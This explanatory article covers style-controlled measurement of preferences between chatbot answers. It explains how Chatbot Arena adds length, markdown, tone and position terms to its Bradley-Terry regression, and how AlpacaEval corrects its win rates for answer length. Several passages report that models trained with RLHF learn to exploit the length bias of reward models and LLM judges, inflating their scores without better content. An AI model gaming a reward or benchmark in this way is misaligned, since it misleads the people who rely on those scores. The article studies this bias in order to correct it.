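# Style-controlled measurement of preferences for markdown, lists and verbosity

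## How votes for an answer mix its content with its presentation

Style-controlled measurement is a family of methods for separating how much people prefer one AI-written answer over another for its content from how much they prefer it for its length and layout. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, rely heavily on people's votes between answers, both to rank models and to train new ones to write answers that would win votes. Long answers tend to win, and so do answers full of headers, bold text and bulleted lists. Chatbots write this formatting in markdown, which uses typed symbols, such as asterisks around a word, to mark how text should be displayed.

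Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. One answer correctly says in a single sentence that it boils at about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of that at sea level. The other gives the wrong figure, 85 °C, in three hundred words with two headers, a bulleted explanation of vapour pressure and a bold tip about cooking at altitude. If the person votes for the second answer, they may have missed the error, noticed it but found the explanation useful anyway, or skimmed both answers and taken the layout as a sign of care. The vote would look the same in each case. A vote for the short answer would be just as hard to interpret, since some people know the right figure and others just dislike long answers. Collecting more votes on this pair would establish which answer people prefer, but not their reasons.

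### Who casts the votes

A pairwise preference records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. The best-known collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The models' names appear only after the vote. The designers asked for comparisons because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard.

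In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Comparative verdicts are therefore fairly steady, but style can still bias them, because a crowd that always leans towards the longer answer will produce a very stable ranking.

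Human votes are slow and expensive, so developers use two substitutes. One is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) uses a judging prompt from earlier work that gives the judge the question and both answers. The criteria it lists are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the last of these is close to a request for length.

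A reward model is trained on pairwise preferences to score a single answer. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. If the reward model has the same bias that distorts an LLM judge's rankings, training passes that bias on to the language model's writing.

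### From votes to a score

Most leaderboards turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single number, its strength. The difference between two strengths predicts who wins:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength A − strength B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength A − strength B))

The sigmoid function turns any difference in strength into a probability that A wins. Equal strengths give 50%, and a large lead for A gives something close to 100%. Equivalently, the difference in strength equals the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability of winning to its probability of losing. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the strengths by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable.

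Arena began with Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts a player's rating after each game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post, explains that Arena switched to Bradley-Terry because most of the language models stay fixed, whereas chess players improve and decline, and because it had the whole history of votes. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

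Raw strengths are small decimals, so leaderboards rescale them into what this field calls Arena scores. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French government's Compar:IA arena, write out the conversion:

score = 1000 + strength × 400 / ln 10

Since 400 / ln 10 is about 174, one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points, and a 400-point gap means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The 1000 is arbitrary because only rating differences affect the predictions. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 1217 on Arena and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1112. Dividing the 105-point gap by 174 gives log-odds of 0.603, which means odds of 1.83 to 1, or a 65% chance that a voter prefers GPT-4-Turbo's answer.

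This calculation uses only the names of the two models and the outcome, so the estimated strengths reflect everything that influenced voters, including both correct facts and bullet points. If a model's long answers raise its log-odds of winning by 0.2 in a typical comparison, its Arena score is about 35 points higher, and no one can tell from the leaderboard where those points came from.

Reward models use the same formula, with the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two models. Unlike those strengths, the scores are computed from the text of the answers. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the recorded choices, and the model can use any feature of the text that helps with the prediction, including its length.

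### How strongly length and winning go together

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how answer length relates to preference in three open datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on technical question-and-answer forums. RLCD is synthetic, and its makers prompted a model for good and bad replies and labelled them accordingly. The researchers first counted how often the preferred answer was also the longer one. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, had a language model write eight answers to each prompt, and computed the correlation between an answer's length and its reward.

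| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The data favored longer answers mildly, but the reward models trained on it favored them strongly. WebGPT had the weakest imbalance, yet it produced the strongest correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason when they followed the reward models through training. On most pairs, the models never became confident either way. Where they did, they were largely following length, including on the pairs they got confidently wrong. Length is easier to learn than most of what makes one answer better than another. Removing the imbalance from the data did not always help much. After the researchers balanced RLCD so that longer and shorter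 answers won equally often, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

The last column of the table covers the language models that the researchers trained with each reward model. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Rewards rose too, but almost all of the gain disappeared when Singhal and colleagues compared old and new answers of similar length. They also trained a model with a score based only on closeness to a target length. It beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. LLM judges decided those comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warned that such judges may favour length themselves. The similar win rates could mean that the reward model had learned little beyond length, or that it shared a bias with the judges.

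These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and are now dated, though Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, still start from the 56–63% range. Reward models no longer all have the same direction of length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models a choice between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The correct solution was either left at its normal length, 171 words on average, or padded to 477. An older reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, chose it less often when it was padded, sometimes selecting a concise incorrect solution instead. Both results are failures, because the padding did not change whether the solution was correct.

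Other judges still favour longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer without being better on safety-critical criteria. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined 419 cases in which GPT-4o, acting as a judge, disagreed with the human choice between two long-form answers. In 248 of them, GPT-4o picked a longer answer where people had preferred the concise one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. Length, formatting and refusal wording correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures meant to capture the qualities those people had been surveyed about, such as factuality and helpfulness. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the qualities, because a word count measures length exactly, while a formula based on surface text measures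 factuality only crudely.

### Planting errors in the answers

A correlation between length and winning doesn't show that voters would accept a worse answer because it is longer. Wu and Aji tested this with answers whose flaws they chose in advance. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions, each in twelve specified ways, then checked and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct, some contained one or several minor factual errors (invented names, wrong numbers), some contained major ones (such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress), and some had correct facts in faulty English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 50 and about 100 words.

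The answers were then compared in pairs by 377 crowd workers, 20 people the paper calls experts, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two LLMs, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji treated each specification as a player and computed its Elo rating. A gap in points means the same as it does on the Arena scale.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
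| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

GPT-4 rated the longer answer with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to winning about 65% of the time. The crowd rated it 62 points higher, or about 59%, and the experts rated the two equally. Experts and both LLM judges rated answers with major errors below the short correct ones, while the crowd rated them above. The crowd gave answers with minor and major errors nearly the same rating (1032 and 1025), which suggests that many workers weren't checking facts, despite a compulsory 20-second wait before they could submit a verdict.

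This is good evidence that length can outweigh accuracy in a vote. It is weaker evidence about presentation itself, because a 50-word answer also contains less information than a 100-word one, and a judge asked to consider the level of detail can reasonably mark it down for that. The expert figures come from only 200 comparisons, and the study did not vary markdown.

### Confounders, mediators and two strategies

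Two ideas from statistics, confounders and mediators, help describe this difficulty precisely. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which distorts the link between them. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling. Age is the confounder, and comparing children of the same age removes the false impression. A mediator is something through which a cause acts. An alarm clock gets people to work on time by waking them up. Someone who compared only people who woke at the same hour would wrongly conclude that alarm clocks are useless, because that comparison removes the clock's effect on when people wake.

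Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on the question. If the question is whether length itself wins votes, thoroughness is a possible confounder. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* gives the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Length can be a mediator when the question is how strong a model is, because the model produces the length and part of its advantage may come from its longer answers. Controlling for length then also removes the credit for any useful material in the extra words.

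Experts' votes also mix content with presentation. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that an LLM had written to different standards of quality. The lawyers tended to prefer the better documents, which were also longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker document in 300 comparisons to reverse which was longer, and asked returning lawyers to judge the new pairs. About 66% of the original preference advantage was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues declined to call this bias, because careful legal work on exceptions and edge cases takes space.

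Researchers have two main ways to separate the effects of content and presentation. One is statistical adjustment, as in Chatbot Arena's style control, which leaves the votes unchanged and adds length and formatting to the regression that estimates the models' strengths. For the Everest question, this means using thousands of other votes to estimate how much a longer or more formatted answer usually gains, and discounting the long answer's win accordingly. The method works on existing votes, but it can adjust only for measured features, and a token count doesn't distinguish padding from explanation.

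The other strategy is to hold content as fixed as possible and vary the style. A researcher would rewrite the 70 °C answer with headers and bullets, reduce the 85 °C answer to plain text, and ask the judges again. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, does something similar, pairing correct and incorrect answers in three styles. The difficulty with this strategy is the rewriting, because it is hard to cut three hundred words to one sentence without losing some of the content.

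## Adding length and markdown to the ranking regression in Chatbot Arena

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model. The Claude models in particular ranked lower than users' reports suggested they should. In August, LMSYS tested whether style explained the mismatch by applying style control to the existing votes, and published the new ranking beside the old one.

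### From two answers to four numbers

LMSYS counted four things in every answer: tokens, markdown headers, bold elements and list items. For each vote it then turned the two counts into a relative difference:

relative difference = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

This is zero when the counts match and never goes beyond 1 or −1. Dividing by the sum makes the measure depend on proportions. LMSYS's example is a pair of answers with 500 and 520 tokens, which are about equally long, and another pair with 20 and 40, which are not. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but the relative differences are 0.02 and 0.33. Any answer twice as long as its rival scores 0.33, whatever the token counts. (AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with LLM judges, instead divides the difference by its standard deviation and passes the result through the tanh function, which flattens extreme values.)

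The same formula is cruder for markdown because many answers contain none. If one answer has no headers, the relative difference is 1 whether the other has one header or twenty, so the feature records only which answer used headers. If neither answer has headers, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which can only sensibly be treated as no difference.

LMSYS then standardised each feature, so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the difference across all votes. This makes the coefficients for length and headers comparable.

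Of the two answers about boiling water on Everest, the three-hundred-word one is about 400 tokens long and the one-sentence one about 30, so the relative difference in length is 370/430, or 0.86. The long answer has all the headers, bold text and bullets, so the other three features are each 1. LMSYS did not publish the standard deviations. If they were 0.3 for length and 0.6 for each markdown feature (figures invented for this example), the long answer would be 2.9 standard deviations ahead on length and 1.7 on each of the others.

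### One regression for models and style

The ordinary regression describes each vote with one column per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and 0 for all the rest. Style control appends four columns for the standardised style features. With A as the left-hand model, the prediction becomes

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength A − strength B + c₁ × length + c₂ × lists + c₃ × headers + c₄ × bold)

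The numbers c₁ to c₄ are the style coefficients. The regression estimates them together with the strengths.

When two answers match on all four counts, the style terms are zero and only the model strengths remain. The gap between two style-controlled Arena scores therefore predicts how often one model would beat the other if their answers had the same length and formatting. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes while always writing one standard deviation more. The raw log-odds are 0.405, a gap of 70 points. With LMSYS's estimated length coefficient of 0.249, length accounts for 43 of those points. The remaining 27 correspond to A winning 54% of the time at equal length.

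The regression estimates the length coefficient from differences between prompts, because comparing wordy models with terse ones cannot separate the effect of length from that of strength. If model A always wrote exactly twice as much as its rivals, either could explain its wins. But models A and B meet many times, and in some of those meetings A's answer is longer, relative to B's, than it usually is. If A also wins more often in those meetings, the estimated effect of length goes up. The regression then uses that estimate to adjust for A's general tendency to write more.

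The regression assumes that voters reward a model's usual length in the same way as its extra length on a particular prompt. It also assumes that one set of coefficients fits recipes, proofs and poems, and that each further standard deviation adds the same amount to the log-odds, so it can't represent a point at which an answer becomes too long.

Length may also correlate with something else that wins votes. A model may write more on the prompts it knows most about. Refusals may also contribute, since they tend to be short and people who wanted an answer seldom vote for them. A model that sometimes refuses will make length look valuable even if voters don't care about length. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a possible further feature but left them out of the first version. It acknowledged that choosing what to control for involves judgement: "The definition of a confounder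 is to some extent up to our interpretation."

### Length counts for much more than markdown

LMSYS ran the regression three times, with different sets of style features.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Since the formula uses the plain sigmoid, the coefficients are natural log-odds, the same unit as the model strengths before rescaling. If two equally strong models write answers with the same formatting and one answer is a standard deviation longer, the odds that the longer one wins are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, which is a 56% chance. In Arena points, the advantage is 0.249 × 174, or about 43. One standard deviation more list items adds only about 5 points, and one standard deviation more of each of lists, headers and bold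 text adds about 13 in total.

Dropping length from the regression more than triples the coefficient for lists and nearly triples the one for bold text. Answers with many bullets also tend to be long, so when the regression has no length term, the markdown terms pick up part of the effect of length. In a linear regression the relation would be exact, and with effects this small it holds approximately here:

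coefficient without length ≈ coefficient with length + 0.249 × (extra length that goes with the feature)

Leaving length out of the regression raises the list coefficient from 0.031 to 0.111. Since 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32, where 0.249 is the length coefficient, an answer with one standard deviation more list items, and no more headers or bold text, was probably about a third of a standard deviation longer. The same calculation gives 0.15 for bold text and 0.08 for headers. Leaving out markdown instead raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267, because markdown has so little effect of its own.

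LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that markdown had a smaller effect. The gap between length and the other factors is large enough to trust for these votes. The order of the three markdown features is much less certain, because their coefficients differ by about 0.01 and LMSYS gave no margins of error.

These figures also show how much less the Everest vote counts when the regression includes style terms. Each vote pulls on the two models' estimated strengths in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the predicted probability. Without style terms, two equally strong models each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, so a win for either pulls with a weight of 0.5. With LMSYS's coefficients and the invented standard deviations, the long answer starts with log-odds of 0.84 in its favour, a 70% chance. Its win then pulls with a weight of only 0.3, while a win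 for the one-sentence answer would pull with 0.7. These weights would be the same if the long answer had given the right temperature.

### Five models in sixth place

Before the adjustment, five models shared sixth place on the overall leaderboard. Afterwards, they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. The table shows those five, followed by four others whose ranks changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
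|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental, August) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o (May) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |

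The top of the ranking was more stable, with the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT first under every specification and two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro second. Further down, many models had nearly the same score, so a few points could move a model several places. Markdown's effect was second-order in the regression, but adding it to a regression that already included length still moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 10th and GPT-4o-mini from 8th to 11th.

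Claude 3 Opus rose furthest, to 8th, when LMSYS controlled only for markdown. That regression inflates the markdown coefficients, as the case of lists shows, so it overcorrects in favor of plainly formatted models. Controlling only for length barely moved Opus, which suggests that it had lost more votes to sparse formatting than to short answers. Grok-2-mini, by contrast, fell from 6th to 15th when LMSYS controlled only for length.

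Llama 3.1 405B ranked 6th overall both before and after the full adjustment, although LMSYS wrote in its summary of the results that the model rose substantially. On the Hard Prompts leaderboard, which covers only the more demanding requests, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 4th to 3rd, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for 1st, and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th.

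Arena could not have corrected for style by counting only votes on hard prompts. Without style control, moving from all prompts to hard ones raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 2nd, but it also raised GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 4th. Voters liked GPT-4o-mini's answers on hard prompts too, and its rank fell only when Arena added style terms to the regression.

These ranks aren't directly comparable with current ones because the 2024 tables allowed ties. The project, since renamed Arena, now gives every model a unique rank and reports the uncertainty separately as a rank spread, the range between the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. A five-way tie for sixth would now appear as five separate ranks with overlapping spreads.

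### Emoji and tone

By early 2025, models on the leaderboard had become noticeably more effusive. In April, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the list of style features to cover this in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding the number of emoji and a five-level tone label, from very negative to very positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the labels after reading the whole conversation, with instructions to classify only how the chatbot expressed itself and to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter.

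| Feature | All style features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length had nearly the same coefficient as eight months earlier. Headers now ranked above lists, which confirms that the order among the markdown features was not stable. The number of emoji made almost no difference, less than one Arena point per standard deviation. Warm tones did better than neutral and negative ones, but part of that advantage disappeared once length and markdown were in the regression, probably because warm answers were also longer or more heavily formatted.

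Every answer has exactly one of the five tone labels, so the regression can only compare tones with one another. A negative coefficient for "neutral" means that neutral answers did worse than warmer ones, not that neutrality loses votes in an absolute sense. Standardising also makes the coefficients of rare labels hard to interpret. If only 2% of votes involved a difference in some tone, one standard deviation would be about 0.14. An answer that had that tone when its rival didn't would then be seven standard deviations ahead, so a tiny coefficient could correspond to a fair-sized effect.

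Chen and colleagues also calculated raw win rates between tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which the researchers attribute to requests such as "Roast me", where people wanted to be insulted. These rates don't adjust for model strength. If the stronger models of early 2025 were also more enthusiastic, their strength explains part of the 64%, and the regression's much smaller figures are a better measure of tone's effect.

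Adding tone and emoji to the regression lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. As in 2024, the models that fell were known for their expressive style.

It is less clear that tone is purely a matter of style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an earlier posting of the same article, prints a sample answer for each level of tone. In the very negative sample, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model correctly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The negative sample scolds the user for an unnecessary detail in a riddle about a girl's sisters, then gives the answer as seven when it should be one. If voters marked that answer down, they may have objected more to the error than to the tone. Two samples can't establish how often tone and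 correctness go together, but a regression that includes only the tone label would attribute both effects to tone.

### From an option to the default

The project that LMSYS started became a company, LMArena, in the spring of 2025. Its relaunch announcement that May described style control as one of the site's features and did not call it the default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry for making style control the default, but it announced an exception to that default in late August, so the switch had happened by then for at least some leaderboards.

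The switch most likely happened between April and July 2025. In April 2025, the article on sentiment compared its results with an "overall" ranking and, separately, with a style-controlled one, so the main ranking then had no style terms. According to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's leaderboard policy, the changelog has covered every change of method since July 2025. Anyone comparing Arena scores from before and after that period should check which version they have, because a model's score could change at the switch even if the model and how people voted on it stayed the same.

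The stability of the style coefficients mattered more once style control became the default. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations in July 2025, found them fairly stable over time. This eases concerns about drift but doesn't show that the coefficients measure the right thing, since a constant confounder would produce a stable error.

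Votes on search answers cast doubt on the assumption that one set of coefficients fits every task. The August 2025 exception concerned the search leaderboard, where models look things up on the web before they answer. Arena had noticed that style affected these votes differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default there again while it studied the difference. The changelog gives no coefficients for search and, up to late October 2026, no outcome of the study. One plausible reason is that longer search answers often contain more sources, so length means something else to the voter, but Arena has not said whether this is the explanation.

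In 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards as a dataset. The text, vision, search and document leaderboards each come with and without style control, so readers can compare the two. The website, image and video leaderboards come only without it. The dataset has no separate version that controls for tone and emoji, although the 2025 article had promised to extend sentiment control to every category.

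LMArena has also published its ranking code, in a package called Arena-Rank that replaces its unmaintained older code. The package contains the Bradley-Terry model and an extension for what the company calls contextual features, which can be used for style control. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such features as one reason for using Bradley-Terry. Other operators have adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), for example, controls for loading time as well as length and markdown.

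### Terms for position and conversation history

In 2026 Arena used the same extension for two influences on votes that were unrelated to how an answer reads. Both came from a new source of votes. Besides running anonymous battles, the site lets people chat with a single model of their choice, and in March 2026 Arena began converting 10% of those sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. The resulting votes counted towards the leaderboards from 12 May. They brought in longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, and each was a clear choice of one answer because Arena discarded cases where the user skipped the vote.

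Arena found that people in these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation that had produced the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the regression behind the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The is_direct_battle term accounts for the left-hand advantage in converted sessions, and same_org_indicator accounts for the same-organisation advantage.

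An earlier case of the second bias appeared on the site that LMArena launched in May 2025, where a person could continue a conversation after voting. Arena then drew two new models and gave both the winning answer as context. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first, but that the decline was smaller when the preceding answer had also come from a Gemini model. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

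Leaving out the same-organisation term would have favoured companies that were already popular. People choose the model they chat with directly, so the most widely used companies supply the most opening turns, and their models would benefit most often from the same-organisation advantage. A left-hand bias is less likely to distort the ranking if each model appears on the left about half the time, but it still adds noise that the regression can remove.

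Correcting for which side of the screen an answer appears on, or which company's model answered before it, uses the same arithmetic as correcting for length but is easier to defend. Neither factor depends on what the model wrote, so discounting them takes away no credit for its answer. Length is part of the answer itself, and whether discounting it removes bias or part of quality is still in dispute.

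### The trials promised in 2024

LMSYS presented style control in 2024 as a first step. It called the analysis observational and said it looked forward to "running prospective randomized trials to assess the effect of length, markdown, and more." In such a trial, Arena might, for instance, add an instruction to be brief to a random half of a model's prompts and compare the model's win rates with and without it. Because both halves would contain the same mix of easy and hard prompts, a tendency to write longer answers to easier prompts could not explain a gap in win rates. The trial would measure the effect of asking for brevity, including any loss of useful content from the shorter answers.

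There is no sign that Arena has run a randomised trial of style. The 2025 article on sentiment still described its analysis as observational and warned that a positive tone might go along with better answers. The changelog, which Arena has kept since July 2025, records changes to vote filters, confidence intervals and the weighting of battles, but no such trial up to 26 October 2026. Arena might not have listed a trial that left the leaderboards unchanged. The closest recorded experiment converted direct chats into battles, which varied the source of the votes but not the style of the answers.

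## Estimating win rates at equal length when a language model judges

Arena needs thousands of votes to place a model, which is too slow for a developer comparing one training run with the next. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, replaces the voters with an LLM judge. It began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and its makers did not correct for length because people had shown similar biases on the data they analysed. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could climb it by making their models write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a correction for length a few months before LMSYS applied style control to human votes.

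### From 805 comparisons to a win rate

AlpacaEval has a fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's web demo. The model under test and a baseline model each answer all of them. In the version that Dubois and colleagues corrected, the baseline was the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, received the two answers in random order. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities, as a percentage, is the model's win rate. Every model is compared with the same baseline on the same instructions, so models can be ranked directly by win rate.

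The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what this figure would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + length coefficient × tanh(d) + instruction term)

d = (length of model's answer − length of baseline's answer) / standard deviation of that difference

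The model term is the difference in strength between the two models, as in Bradley-Terry. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being harder to beat on some instructions than on others. It multiplies each instruction's estimated difficulty by a coefficient that measures how strongly difficulty affects the tested model relative to the baseline. Difficulty doesn't depend on which model is being tested, but including it explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise.

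The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens further out, with tanh(1) = 0.76, tanh(2) = 0.96 and tanh(3) = 0.995. The first standard deviation of extra length therefore adds 0.76 times the length coefficient to the log-odds, the second adds 0.20 times the coefficient, and the third adds 0.03 times. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. Unlike Arena's relative difference, d depends on the absolute gap, so 370 extra tokens count the same whether the shorter answer has 30 tokens or 3,000.

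After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability of winning for each instruction and average the results. In an invented example, a model has a model term of −0.80, a length coefficient of 1.0 and an instruction term of zero, and its answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is then −0.76, so the log-odds are −0.80 − 0.76 = −1.56, a 17% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.80, a 31% chance. The model is still weaker than the baseline, but nearly half of its deficit in log-odds came from writing less.

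The difficulty estimates come from one regression across all the models on the leaderboard. The remaining numbers come from a separate regression for each model, so adding a model leaves the existing scores unchanged. Each model therefore has its own length coefficient, whereas Arena's regression uses one for all models. As at Arena, the estimate depends on variation between prompts. If almost all of a model's answers are much shorter than the baseline's, few comparisons are near equal length, and its controlled win rate is largely an extrapolation.

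### Why swapping the models must give complementary win rates

If a judge prefers model A's answers to model B's 30% of the time, it prefers B's 70% of the time. A corrected win rate should keep this property, since otherwise each model could appear to beat the other. The regression keeps it because swapping the models reverses the sign of every term: the difference in strength, the instruction term, and the length term, where d becomes −d and tanh(−d) = −tanh(d). Since sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x), the two probabilities add up to one. The invented model's 31% against the baseline therefore becomes 69% for the baseline. A model compared with itself has zero for every term and gets exactly 50%.

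Some plausible corrections would fail this test. Suppose someone included a term for the combined length of both answers that adds 0.3 to the log-odds. A swap doesn't change this length, so the log-odds would rise both times, from −0.80 to −0.50 and from 0.80 to 1.10. The win rates would be 38% and 75%, which add up to 113% instead of 100%.

### The tests in 2024

Dubois and colleagues first asked whether a developer could still gain by changing a model's verbosity. They told several models either to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible.

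| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: verbose | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

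Before the correction, one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. On the log-odds scale, the correction removed nearly 80% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and verbose versions, but only about 40% of the gap for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, because a model told to be concise can leave out things the reader needs.

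The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose five, while an open model that Snorkel had tuned on preferences fell eight. Opus's win rate against the baseline rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, and the Snorkel model's fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models trained with RLHF generally lost the most. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with developers exploiting the judge's length bias, perhaps by targeting AlpacaEval.

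Controlling for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 on the 38 models that appeared in both. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement may partly be due to chance. Length also still affected Arena's ranking at the time. The higher correlation therefore suggests that length had distorted AlpacaEval's ranking more than Arena's, but it can't show that either ranking reflected what people would prefer at equal length.

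### Two simpler corrections and an attack

Others had proposed simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate splits the comparisons into those where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter, and gives the two groups equal weight. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues compared both with their own method.

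| Method | Rank correlation with Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

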